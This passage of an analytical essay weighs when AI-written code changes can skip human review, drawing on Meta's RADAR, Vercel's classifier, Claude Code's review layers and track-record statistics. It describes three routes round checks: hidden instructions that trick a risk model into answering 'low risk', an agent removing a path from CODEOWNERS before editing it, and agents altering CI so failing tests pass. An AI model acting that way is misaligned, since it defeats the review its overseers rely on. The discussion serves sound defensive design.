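These differences are too large to be chance, but they don't show that skipping review is harmless. RADAR picks the changes least likely to cause trouble, so they should have lower incident rates whether or not anyone reviews them. Meta's earlier data suggest how much lower. When Abreu and colleagues ranked the 181,052 changes with their best model, the riskier half contained 88.5% of the incidents, or about one per 335 changes, compared with one per 2,600 in the safer half. Meta's normal process included review for both halves, so sorting alone produced the nearly eightfold difference.

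RADAR's fiftyfold difference is larger, but RADAR also sorts changes more finely. It adds exclusions, vetted sources and an AI reviewer to the score, which Meta has continued to develop since 2023. Selection could plausibly account for the entire gap. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random and that their figures are not causal estimates. This evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that Meta widened the system's scope "without degrading safety".

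The rates may also understate the risk of the changes RADAR landed, because Adams and colleagues divide reverts and incidents by all the changes it reviewed, including more than 200,000 that it did not land. If every revert and incident came from landed changes, the rates per landed change would be about 1.6 times as high. The revert rate would then be roughly half that of other changes, and the incident rate roughly a thirtieth.

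Even an incident rate one-thirtieth that of other changes would be useful evidence for the decision rule. When nobody reviews a group of changes, every harmful one gets through, so the observed incident rate directly estimates p for harm serious enough to count as an incident. If Meta's other changes still cause incidents at the 2023 rate of 0.17%, a thirtieth of that is about one incident per 18,000 changes. If a review costs $20, skipping it saves money as long as the average incident costs less than about $360,000, even if reviewers would have caught every one. RADAR's results therefore support skipping review of these changes because so few of them cause incidents, but they don't show that review would have failed to prevent those incidents.

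Meta's paper also has some evidence on this in a footnote. Experts examined all the incidents, and none "were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". This seems to mean that a reviewer would not have caught any of them, which would make c close to zero for these changes. But the wording is ambiguous, the paper doesn't give the number of incidents, and people who know how an incident unfolded may find it hard to judge what a reviewer would have noticed beforehand.

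Meta also moved the risk threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile, after which RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues give no approval rate from before the move, so its effect on approvals is unknown. Its effect on safety is also unknown, because the reported revert and incident rates cover all 535,290 changes and don't separate those before the move from those after it. The incident rate among the newly admitted changes, those between the 25th and 50th percentiles, would be more informative, because a problem there could easily be hidden in an average over the whole period.

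Adams and colleagues also state that RADAR reduces the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible, since a 100% reduction would already bring the time to zero. DX's *What are code reviews even for* takes the figure to mean that changes close 3.3 times faster, a reduction of about 70%. If Meta instead meant that human-reviewed changes take 330% longer, the reduction is about 77%. Adams and colleagues don't give the times themselves, so readers can't tell which is right. The other reported saving, a 35% fall in the median time that changes spend waiting for and undergoing review, is at least possible.

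### What a fair comparison would look like

To measure what review adds, Meta could randomly choose half of the changes that pass all of RADAR's gates to land immediately and send the other half to a human reviewer first. The two groups would have the same mix of sources, sizes and risk scores, so any difference in later incidents would come from the review or from chance. Meta would have to count each change in its assigned group, even if an author in the first group asked for a review anyway.

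Meta has already run a randomised trial of code review, though on risky changes. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues split 15,794 changes in the riskiest 5% into two groups by ID number. One group had the normal review. For the other, the system added a recommended reviewer and warned the author if they tried to land the change without resolving the risk.

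With the extra attention, authors abandoned 13% more changes, reviewers wrote 6% more comments, and 9.6% more changes ended with a risk score below the high-risk threshold. The time from publishing a change to landing it rose by only 0.45%. However, Paraspatki and colleagues did not measure incidents, and a lower risk score is only a prediction that a change is safer. The trial shows that Meta can assign reviews at random without much disruption.

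A trial that counted incidents among low-risk changes would have to be very large. If one unreviewed change in 18,000 causes an incident and review prevents half of these incidents, Meta would need about 850,000 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each group would be about five times the number of changes RADAR had landed in total. A trial that counted reverts would produce a result sooner because they are more common, although teams sometimes revert a harmless change as a precaution.

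Vercel has come closer to a like-for-like comparison, because it compared low-risk changes with each other. A language model labels each change to the company's codebase as high or low risk, and low-risk changes can merge without a reviewer. The team reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and two of the 513 that were still reviewed. Vercel concludes that skipping review "made no measurable difference".

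Vercel did not assign these changes at random either. Reviews were voluntary, and authors may have asked for one when they were less sure of their work, which would make the reviewed group riskier from the start. Reverts are also so rare that Vercel would need about 12,000 changes in each group to reliably detect a difference between revert rates of 0.2% and 0.4%. The results are better evidence that the labels work, since the revert rate was about 0.2% for all low-risk changes, compared with 1.7% for the whole codebase before the experiment.

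### Models that judge risk and what they miss

Meta trained its risk score on records of past incidents that few other companies could match. A much smaller firm could use Vercel's approach, which relies on a general-purpose model with written instructions and costs about five cents per assessment. Vercel treats changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure as high risk, and styling, documentation, tests and refactoring as low risk. The model has to quote the relevant lines of code before giving its label, so that it judges the change itself and not just the title. Anthropic sorts whole projects in a similar way, and lets teams approve their own launches when Claude rates the security risk as low enough.

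These models are dangerous when they label a risky change safe. Vercel's model marks 92% of security changes and 93% of data-integrity changes as high risk, so around one in thirteen of these changes could merge without review if the company had no other rule. Prime Video's model found 78.8% of the risky changes in past data. If 5% of all changes were risky, as in the company's history, about 1.1% of the changes the model cleared would still cause an incident. That is much lower than 5%, but the payments change in the earlier example needed a review at about the same level of risk. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* suggests that the model could let most safe changes through during live events without compromising safety, but the company had not yet tried it alongside real deployments.

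An attacker, or an agent that has picked up hidden instructions, could also try to deceive a model that reads the change by putting text in the code that tells it to answer "low risk". Vercel strips out invisible characters, gives the model no tools and never automatically approves changes from untrusted authors. It also cites research in which attackers bypassed 12 published defences between 71% and 100% of the time. A successful attack would get a high-risk change labelled as low risk, so Vercel underestimates the danger when it describes the worst case as a single low-risk change merging without review.

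### Rules based on files

A simpler way to sort changes is by the files they touch. The claims company could list the directories for payments, login, customer data and infrastructure as high risk, and its help pages, stylesheets and images as low risk. A change would need human review if it touched any file that was high risk or on neither list. Hidden instructions cannot alter the result of such a rule, and anyone can check the result later from the names of the changed files.

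Meta used to choose changes for its code freezes using lists of risky paths picked by experts, but it abandoned this method. Abreu and colleagues describe the lists as reflecting the experts' perception of risk and needing constant manual updates. The lists were also imprecise, since a change that only edited a comment counted as risky if the file was listed. These drawbacks are easier for a small firm to tolerate, because a few dozen paths don't take long to maintain and an unnecessary review of a comment takes only a few minutes.

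Omissions are more serious because a file that looks harmless can control something important. Configuration files are one example, and Meta reports that configuration changes are another large source of its incidents, after code changes. If the list treats every unlisted file as high risk, a forgotten file at least gets an unnecessary review rather than none.

Vercel combines both methods. Its model sorts most changes, but two rules override it. A change to 100 or more files always counts as high risk, and changes to certain protected paths always require a person's review. This is sensible because the model can handle varied, ordinary changes, while the fixed rules cover the places where a wrong label would do the most harm.

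Vercel defines its protected paths in a CODEOWNERS file, which assigns parts of a codebase on GitHub to named people or teams. According to GitHub's *About code owners*, administrators can require an owner's approval before a change merges. But anyone with write access to the repository can edit the CODEOWNERS file, and a coding agent may well have that access.

If the file that defines the rule counts as low risk, an agent could bypass the rule in two steps. Its first change removes the payments directory from the protected list, a one-line edit to a text file that merges without review. Its second change edits the payments code, which now counts as low risk too. The agent might remove the line without intending any harm, either while tidying up an outdated list or because the line blocks its task.

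The files that define the rule must therefore be classed as high risk. They include the list of protected paths, the instructions for any model that labels changes, and the scripts that run the merge gate. The automated checks need similar protection because the p in the decision rule is valid only for changes that have passed them. An agent that can switch off a failing test can make almost any change pass. RADAR, for example, bars runbooks with "test" in their names from landing changes automatically, so that bots can't alter Meta's test infrastructure without human oversight.

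## Automated checks, AI reviewers and rollback

An organisation that releases changes no person has read needs other safeguards. Tests, scans and AI reviewers can stop a harmful change before it merges, which lowers p in the decision rule. Staged release and rollback (restoring an earlier version) limit the loss if a harmful change gets through. The Claude Code team relies heavily on both kinds of safeguard. Wang reports that Claude writes about 90% of the team's code and that machines now do most of the reading.

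### The Claude Code team's layers

The team doesn't treat "did a human read the code?" as the main question. It asks what could go wrong with a change and which check is best placed to catch that. In the claims panel example, each layer would suit a different fault:

| Layer | A fault it could catch | A fault it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | The panel shows "paid" for a rejected claim | A claim status that the tests leave out |
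| AI code review | The panel stores one customer's answer and shows it to another | A rule that only the claims staff know |
| Security review | Customers can open other people's claims by editing the web address | A weakness in a system outside the codebase |
| Merge queue | Another change has just renamed a status the panel looks for | A conflict that no test covers |
| Staged release | The panel fails on unusual real claims | A rare fault, or one that nobody notices |

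CI checks the code's style and types, runs tests on several platforms, and builds and packages the software. These checks work best where there is a definite right answer, and they don't get worse as the number of changes in a day grows.

In the AI code review, several agents search for bugs in parallel, then other agents vote on whether each reported bug is real. Voting removes false alarms, but it can't catch a bug that no agent reported.

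Review by agents can also go on for too long. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a pull request that went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. In *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), the developer paddo says the team's reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. A limit makes sense because every fix can introduce new bugs. On one of paddo's pull requests, each round found more refund bugs, some of which may have come from the previous round's fixes.

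People still have to approve changes to billing, the automatic updater and the CI files, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's. The team tracks how much human time it uses by recording people's approvals and comments and how long pull requests wait for a person. It looks at the 95th percentile of approvals as well as the median, because the median could be low even if a minority of changes take up a lot of people's time.

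### Fewer reverts per change

From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests the team merged more than doubled, while the share it reverted fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging for a team trying to review less by hand, but the number of bad changes that reached users may not have fallen. If merges exactly doubled and the revert rate fell by exactly 40%, a team that used to revert 50 of 1,000 changes would now revert 60 of 2,000.

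The revert rate can also fall without any improvement in the code. Instead of reverting a faulty change, the team sometimes "fixes forward" by merging a new change that repairs the fault, or turns off a flag, and neither counts as a revert. Repairs take less effort with agents, so engineers may well choose them more often than before. Agents may also have split the work into smaller changes, each less likely to need reverting.

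Even if the code did improve, the comparison can't show whether any one layer or the reduction in human review was responsible. The models that write and review the code may have become more capable over the summer, and the team had no comparison group that kept its old process. The total for the whole codebase also combines changes that no person reviewed with changes that two people approved. The figures are still good evidence that the team could double its output without a higher revert rate.

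### Why layers need to fail independently

Two checks are independent if a miss by one does not make a miss by the other more likely. If two independent checks each miss 10% of faulty changes, then out of 1,000 faulty changes, the first check misses 100 and the second misses 10 of those, so 1% get through.

Now suppose that 80 of the 1,000 faults lie in a blind spot that both checks share. Each check misses all 80, plus 20 of the other 920, so its overall miss rate is still 10%. The second check catches nearly all of the 20 that the first misses outside the blind spot, so about 80 faults (8%) get through. That is eight times as many as before, even though each check performs just as well when tested separately. Adding a third check with the same blind spot would still let about 80 faults through. In the original example, where the checks were independent, a third independent check with the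 same miss rate would cut the number of missed faults from 10 to 1.

Most pairs of checks probably fall somewhere between these cases. If r is the correlation between their misses, the share of faults that gets past both is

0.01 + 0.09r

When r is 0.2, the share that gets through is 2.8%, nearly three times the share for independent checks. A fairly small overlap between checks can therefore remove much of the benefit of adding a second one.

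In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, human testers and an AI classifier tended to miss the same commands. The testers refused 13.6% of all the commands, but only 6 of the 116 that the classifier allowed. If their misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of those. A human reviewer is therefore not automatically independent of an AI reviewer, perhaps because some dangerous commands look harmless to both.

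### Agents that check their own work

The agent's own tests can't catch the claims panel's missing fifth state, because the agent read documentation that listed four states and wrote both the code and the tests for those four. The tests can still catch slips in the code and later changes that break the panel. But they are based on the agent's understanding of the task, so passing them is little evidence that the understanding was right. A test based on a sample of recent claims would be much more independent, because the sample would probably include the state that the documentation left out.

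A second agent with a fresh context is a partial remedy, because the first agent's reasoning can't bias it toward accepting a doubtful choice. It can catch careless errors and edits nobody asked for. But if it runs on the same model, it may have the same weaknesses, and if it reads the same outdated documentation, it will also expect four states.

paddo objects that every reviewer in the Claude Code team's process is Claude, so that the votes on each finding aren't independent. To test models, paddo has them redo real changes from a company codebase and then runs the tests that came with the original fix. On one change, Anthropic's Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol left out the same instruction in all four of its runs at different effort settings. Running a model again did little to remove these errors.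 On another change, models from every lab failed, so switching models doesn't remove every shared blind spot either.

paddo also looked at 51 reviews in which a second model examined a change that Claude had already reviewed. In 29 of them, the second model found a serious bug, such as a refund that the code counted twice after a payment timed out. This is weaker evidence than it looks. One large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews, and some bugs arrived in commits made after Claude's review. There was also no comparison with a second review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs just by looking again. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong, according to Claude, which checked them all and could have dismissed real bugs that fell in its own blind spot.

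*Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders...* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for software managers. Of the respondents, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. The sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and would benefit if companies decided they needed a separate reviewer.

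These organisations may still review code themselves. In the survey, 82% of respondents said developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges, so at least 29% must have both arrangements if the same people answered both questions. It is less clear how much the manual review adds, because 58% said they understand the intent of a change but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Paul Nashawaty, an analyst Kerner interviewed, supports AI review but wouldn't rely on the agent that wrote the code "to be the final validator".

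### Agents that change the checks

A check is not independent at all if the agent whose work it tests can alter it. CI configuration files usually sit in the same codebase as the software, so an agent whose claims panel fails its tests on one type of phone could edit those files to skip the tests instead of fixing the panel. A script that records failed tests as passing has the same effect, because every later layer then relies on a false result.

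Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, call this a circular verification failure. They examined 26,999 merged pull requests from June and July 2025 in public projects with more than 100 stars. About 4.5% of the agents' pull requests changed both the application and its deployment infrastructure, which includes CI files. Depending on the dataset, between 43.1% and 56.2% of these merged without outside review, in a median time of under 31 minutes.

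In the dataset that included human authors, 73.4% of people's pull requests that combined application and infrastructure code received a review, compared with 36.2% of agents'. Agents often act through a project member who has permission to merge, which could explain some of this gap. But even among outside contributors without that permission, the odds of human review were 63.7% lower for agents. For example, if people's changes had a 75% chance of review, agents' changes would have about a 52% chance.

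The study shows that, in mid-2025, many public projects had no effective rule to send agents' infrastructure changes to a person for review. It doesn't show how often agents weaken their own tests. Infrastructure here also includes the containers that package software and the files that set up servers, so many of the changes would not have touched CI. Soualhi and Suleiman measured review and delay rather than later failures. The 36.2% figure is based on only about 115 pull requests, and the two datasets give opposite results on whether editing infrastructure makes review of an agent's change more or less likely.

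Besides classing CI files as high risk, a company can have CI use the configuration in the shared codebase instead of the one in the change under test. Keeping edits to those files in their own pull requests also helps, because a reviewer could easily overlook one altered line of CI configuration among 40 files of new features.

### Release and rollback

Staged release is a more independent check than another reading of the code because it adds new information. Every check before the merge could rely on the mistaken assumption that claims have four states, but the first customer with a claim in the fifth state will see a blank panel regardless of the documentation.

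How well a staged rollout works depends on how many people use the feature in each stage. Suppose a fault affects one in 1,000 customers, and the claims company first shows the panel to 500 customers a day. The chance that at least one customer meets the fault is about 39% on the first day and about 97% after a week, if the customers are different each day. If the company had released the panel to all 50,000 daily customers at once, about 50 would have met the fault on the first day. A slower rollout reveals rarer faults while few people are exposed, but it delays improvements, and someone still has to notice the problem and report it. The Claude Code team releases new code to Anthropic's employees first, which helps because they can report problems directly to the author.

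Flags make recovery easier when many changes go out together. If the panel has its own flag, the engineer on call can turn it off without removing 30 unrelated changes from the same release. But someone has to test the software with the flag off as well as on, because later changes may depend on the new code.

Rollback restores code, but it can't retrieve money that the claims system has already paid or make a leaked medical record private again. An older version of the software may also be unable to read data that the newer version has saved.

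A hurried rollback can make things worse. When Knight Capital's orders went wrong in 2012, its staff removed the new code from the seven servers where they had installed it correctly. According to the SEC's order, this worsened the problem because those servers still held the old, defective code and began to run it. The ability to roll back therefore justifies less review only when the organisation knows that the earlier version is safe and the damage is reversible. Damage from changes to payments often can't be reversed, even when the new code is behind a feature flag.

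### What studies of AI reviewers measure

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) introduced a version of the company's AI reviewer to customers in March. Before Anthropic used the reviewer, 16% of the company's pull requests received substantive review comments, and by March 54% did. It once flagged a one-line change that would have broken logins to a live service, and the engineer said they would not have caught it alone. Engineers marked less than 1% of its findings as incorrect.

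These figures suggest that the reviewer finds real problems and raises few false alarms, but they don't measure how many faults it misses. A reviewer that reported only the most obvious bug in each change could have almost all its findings accepted. Engineers may also ignore wrong findings without marking them as wrong.

According to paddo, the Claude Code team turns every past incident into a test case for its AI reviewer and drops any change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or model that doesn't raise the score. This measure is more useful because it directly tests whether the reviewer would catch faults that have already caused harm. A high score could still give false confidence about new kinds of fault, and faults that nobody has noticed never become test cases.

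In March, Anthropic said a thorough AI review took about 20 minutes and cost $15 to $25 on average. At that price, an AI review of the text fix in the earlier example would be even harder to justify than a $10 human review. Anthropic now offers quick, standard and deep reviews, so a company can match the cost of an AI review to the risk of the change.

Independent research on AI reviewers has mostly measured whether changes merge. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026) studied 3,109 pull requests from agents in public GitHub projects. They mainly compared pull requests that received comments but no formal approval or request for changes. Of these, 45.20% (127 of 281) merged when only AI reviewers commented, compared with 68.37% (804 of 1,176) when only people did. They conclude that AI reviewers can't effectively replace human ones.

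Merge rates are too weak a measure to support that conclusion. A reviewer who approves everything will have a higher merge rate than one who finds the fatal flaw in every bad change. The difference may also come from which changes people choose to discuss. An AI reviewer often comments automatically on every pull request, including those the maintainers have no interest in, whereas a person's comment is a sign that somebody cares about the change. Neglect probably explains part of the gap, since 19.93% of the pull requests with only AI comments were still open, compared with 10.03% of those with only human comments.

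Chowdhury and Ferdous also argue that useless comments contribute to the low merge rate. In the 98 pull requests that had only AI comments and closed without merging, they used keywords and manual checks to identify comments about important matters such as crashes, security or architecture. In 60.2% of these pull requests, at most 30% of the comments qualified. But they did not apply the same measure to pull requests that merged, so they can't tell whether poor comments were more common among those that didn't. The most common bot in this group, which accounted for 36 of the 98 pull requests, posts alerts from GitHub's security scanner, which is different from having a model read the whole change.

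To compare AI and human reviewers properly, researchers would have to give both the same changes with known faults, then count the faults each finds and the false ones each reports. They should also count the faults both miss, because a company deciding whether to keep a human reviewer needs to know what that person adds to the AI review.

### Whether agents can replace human reviewers

*The End of Code Review*, by the computer scientist Martin Monperrus, is the fullest argument that AI reviewers can replace human ones. Monperrus starts with how much agents have improved. The best systems went from solving under 2% to more than 80% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent reviewing a change can consult the full codebase, its history and its tests, and can write and test a fix during the review.

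Monperrus argues that human review of agents' code provides little assurance. Agents write plausible code whose errors are hard to spot by reading, so reviewers approve it because it looks right and passes the tests. As agents get better at finding faults, fewer remain for people to catch, but human review takes just as much time and causes just as much delay. He concludes that for routine changes, the benefit already no longer justifies the time and delay. He would have an independent agent inspect each change and call in a person only when the agent is uncertain or the risk is high.

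SWE-bench is only indirect evidence of whether agents can find faults that a project's tests don't cover, because it measures whether they can write fixes that pass those tests. But agents have kept improving since the paper came out in June 2026, so lack of skill is probably not the main obstacle.

Monperrus himself raises two more serious objections, shared blind spots and deception. If the same family of models writes and reviews the code, it may miss the weaknesses it tends to produce. He suggests requiring agreement between several agents, preferably based on different models, and training reviewers to report uncertainty. Hidden instructions can deceive a reviewing agent just as they can a risk classifier, and he accepts that nobody has fully solved this. The same hidden instruction could deceive several models, so an organisation that accepts changes from strangers has good reason to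 keep a person or a fixed rule in the process.

The hardest objection to answer is that a change may depend on requirements no agent has seen. Monperrus would keep human review for such changes. The claims panel is one of them, but nobody involved knows it. The agent has no reason to report uncertainty because the documentation appears complete, and a risk classifier would probably treat a display panel as routine. Better reasoning alone won't reveal a fact missing from everything the agent can read. A company can reduce this problem by giving agents access to more of what its staff know and by asking someone from the claims department to approve the plan. It can also accept that staged release will sometimes be the first check to find the mistake.

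Monperrus's argument that people approve agents' code without understanding it is also weaker against selective review. Someone who has to read 200 changes in a sprint will probably skim, but the same person might read five dangerous ones closely. Monperrus wants to keep human oversight for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code where a named person must be accountable, which is close to the Claude Code team's policy. Osmani, who helped write the team's account, uses agents to sort incoming pull requests on his own projects. But he still calls review the most valuable skill in software now, because the slow step is a person becoming confident that a change is right.

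Companies can already buy much of what Monperrus proposes. In March Anthropic described approving a pull request as "still a human call". On 23 November it introduced Claude Ship, a set of agents including one that can approve changes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude Ship*, calls this the most delicate part of the product. Each team writes a policy file that determines which changes Claude may approve and which need a person (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*).

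According to Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed, because a rule that lets Claude approve does not start a code review by itself. To prevent this, a team has to make a passed review a condition of the approval. The policy also can't take CI results into account, so the team must separately require CI to pass before a merge. If the policy requires one person, the author can be that person.

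Pogorelec reports that Anthropic advises most customers to begin in an observe-only mode, in which the policy's decisions appear on each pull request but don't take effect, and people review the changes as before. A company could use this period to collect the changes that Claude would have approved but a person stopped, since its other layers would have had to catch the faults in them.

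## What an agent's track record can prove

A company that runs Claude Ship in observe-only mode gets a list of the changes Claude would have approved and what happened to each. This list is the start of a track record, which is the measured outcomes of a defined agent configuration on a defined kind of change over a stated period. A good track record is a reason to believe that a change is unlikely to be harmful, which means a low p in the decision rule. But people often trust an agent before its record can justify that trust, and a record may stop applying when the agent changes.

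### How people come to trust agents

Claude Code's users give it more freedom as they gain experience with it. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

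Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but by watching and stepping in instead of approving each action. That is plausible, though many interruptions have nothing to do with mistakes. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and sometimes the user wanted to take over. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more input.

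Auto-approval could also have risen without individuals changing their minds, because the heaviest users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

The study doesn't measure whether the agent deserved this trust. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded. Code that completes a task can also still cause problems after it is merged.

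In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) report further results from what appears to be the same survey of 239 practitioners as their earlier paper. Of the respondents, 64.9% said they initially trust AI-written changes less than human-written ones. When a person wrote the change, 77.9% said the author's track record influences their trust. When an AI wrote it, 57.5% said they consider the expertise of the person who prompted it, and 32.3% said they consider the tool's reputation. The questionnaire offered track record as an answer only for human authors, so it can't show whether reviewers would use an agent's record if they had one.

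Reviewers say they want evidence about the specific change they are reviewing. For AI-written changes, 55.2% said they usually feel ready to approve once they can reason through all the critical cases themselves, compared with 28.5% for human-written changes. Tests of the risky behaviour were enough for only 23.8% when the change was AI-written, compared with 41.0% when it was human-written. If they couldn't verify part of an AI-written change in time, 43.9% would block it, more than twice the share who would block a human-written one. Respondents who had reviewed more AI-written changes were only slightly less distrustful.

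These answers fit poorly with the finding by Yu and colleagues that reviewers became more likely to approve agents' changes as they saw more of them. Neither the users' growing trust nor the reviewers' caution measures how often an agent's changes fail, so an organisation has to count the failures.

### How many clean changes are enough

If each of an agent's changes independently has the same chance p of failing, the chance that n changes in a row are all clean is (1 − p)^n. Even a fairly bad agent, one that fails on 1% of its changes, has a 37% chance of making 100 clean changes in a row.

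To turn a clean record into a limit on p, an organisation can work out the failure rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is close to 3/n unless n is small. Supporting a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 clean changes.

| Clean changes in a row | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
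|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 74 | 4% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 900 | 0.33% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The number of clean changes an organisation needs depends on which kind of change it wants to stop reviewing. In the earlier example of the claims company, reviewing help-page corrections broke even at a harm rate of 4%. The company could therefore stop reviewing them after 74 clean ones, which an agent might produce in a week. Reviewing payments changes broke even at 0.33%, so the company would need about 900 clean ones before it could stop. A small company might take years to make that many changes to its payments code, and it should keep reviewing any that could bankrupt it, whatever the agent's record.

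While people still review the agent's changes, the company has to count as failures both the harmful faults that reviewers catch and those found later. Otherwise it measures the agent and the reviewers together, and can't use the result to justify removing the reviewers.

One failure in n changes raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a company that finds one failure among 3,000 changes can support only a claim that the rate is below about 1 in 630. To support a bound of 1 in 1,000, it would need about 4,740 changes in total with only that one failure, or about 6,300 with two.

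The company should also decide in advance when it will stop counting. Suppose it plans to accept the agent if the first 3,000 changes produce no failures but, if one fails, to continue to 4,740 and accept the agent if there are no more failures. An agent that averages one failure per 1,000 changes would then have a 7.6% chance of passing instead of the intended 5%, and each further extension would raise that chance.

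### Hidden faults and shared faults

A change counts as clean until somebody finds a fault in it. If only a share d of the faults has surfaced, the upper bound on the failure rate after n clean changes becomes about 3/(n·d). With half of the faults still hidden, for example, a company would need 6,000 clean changes to support a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000.

Recent changes are the main problem because their faults have had less time to surface. Suppose the claims company has 3,000 clean changes, but 2,000 of them merged in the past week. If 90% of the faults in the older changes would have surfaced by now, but only 20% of those in the newer ones, the record counts as about 1,300 clean changes (900 + 400). It supports a failure rate of about 1 in 430. The company could estimate these percentages from how long past faults took to appear, but the estimates would leave out faults that nobody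 has found yet.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, cite data on several large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running time. One user could safely ignore such a fault, but across 5,000 running copies of the software, it would cause an error about once a year.

Failures may also be correlated. The 3,000 changes might be 30 batches of 100, with the changes in each batch solving the same problem in the same way. If all the changes in a batch succeed or fail together, the company has only 30 independent results, and the upper bound is 9.5% instead of 0.1%. The claims panel's missing fifth state could cause correlated failures, because an agent that relied on the outdated documentation would repeat the mistake on every page it built. The true bound is probably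 somewhere between the two figures, but the company can't tell where from a clean record, because there are no failures to check for clustering.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that a system with no failures can sometimes justify less confidence than one with a few. A few isolated failures suggest that failures don't come in clusters, whereas an unbroken run of successes would also be expected if each result tended to repeat the last.

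Changes to one codebase can also interfere with each other. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents chains of requests on the same codebase and examined where they first failed. For every model, the most common first failure was a regression, in which the agent did what the request asked but broke something that used to work. In one case, an agent concluded that there was nothing to preserve and redesigned code it had written for an earlier request. Two of that request's tests then failed. A company that looked only at which code had stopped working could easily blame the wrong change.

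### Starting beliefs and the limits of testing

The upper bound ignores anything the company knew about the agent beforehand. Bayesian methods include this knowledge by starting with a belief about the failure rate and updating it as results come in. Suppose a company thinks that an agent's failure rate is equally likely to be 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000:

| Failure rate | Starting belief | After 300 clean changes | After 3,000 clean changes |
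|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 33% | 3% | Almost 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 33% | 42% | 6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 33% | 55% | 94% |

The first 300 clean changes almost rule out the worst of these rates but do little to distinguish between the other two. A short trial can therefore protect a company from a terrible agent without showing that its agent is very good.

Littlewood and Strigini used a Bayesian argument to show how little testing can prove about very reliable software. If an observer starts with no knowledge of the software and it runs for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t is

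t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Software that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running that long again without failing. Regulators often require critical systems on civil aircraft to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even odds of a billion hours without failure would require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years.

If every failure rate seemed equally likely before an agent made any changes, a record of 3,000 clean changes gives about even odds that the next 3,000 will all be clean. A company that merges 1,000 of the agent's changes a day will merge those next 3,000 in three days.

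A more optimistic starting belief would improve these odds, but the company needs a reason to hold it. In another of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, testers want even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but they can test it for only a thousand hours. They more or less have to believe it will run that long before they start testing.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at the debate over the 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that the limit on what testing can prove depends on the system and on how much evidence people can practically collect. They reject some readers' view that the 1993 paper set a fixed limit. They note that faster computers have made very long tests feasible, but that confidence then depends more on the test oracle, the means of deciding whether each result is correct.

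An agent's track record can realistically show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for common, routine changes. Showing that mistakes like Knight Capital's are rare enough is unrealistic, because the firm would have needed about 2 million similar changes without one.

Bayesian methods require a complete starting belief, which people rarely have good grounds for. With conservative Bayesian inference, people need to state only what they can defend, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. The method then gives the most pessimistic result across all starting beliefs consistent with that statement. Researchers are still extending the method. For example, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst-case odds that software will keep running without failure.

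### What a record applies to

Littlewood and Strigini warn that the same software may fail often for one user and rarely for another, so it has no single reliability. A coding agent's record likewise reflects a particular combination of model, tools, instructions, codebase and kind of task. A few thousand error-free corrections to help pages provide almost no evidence of how reliably the same agent changes payments code.

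The agent program that runs a model can greatly affect its success rate. *Update from Hell* (2026) tested agents on 203 tasks that involved upgrading the outside software a project depends on. Running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in different agent programs, such as Claude Code and Codex, changed its success rate by up to 14.8 percentage points. The difference was 4.4 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0 for Gemini, so a company can't assume the effect of switching programs will be small or large.

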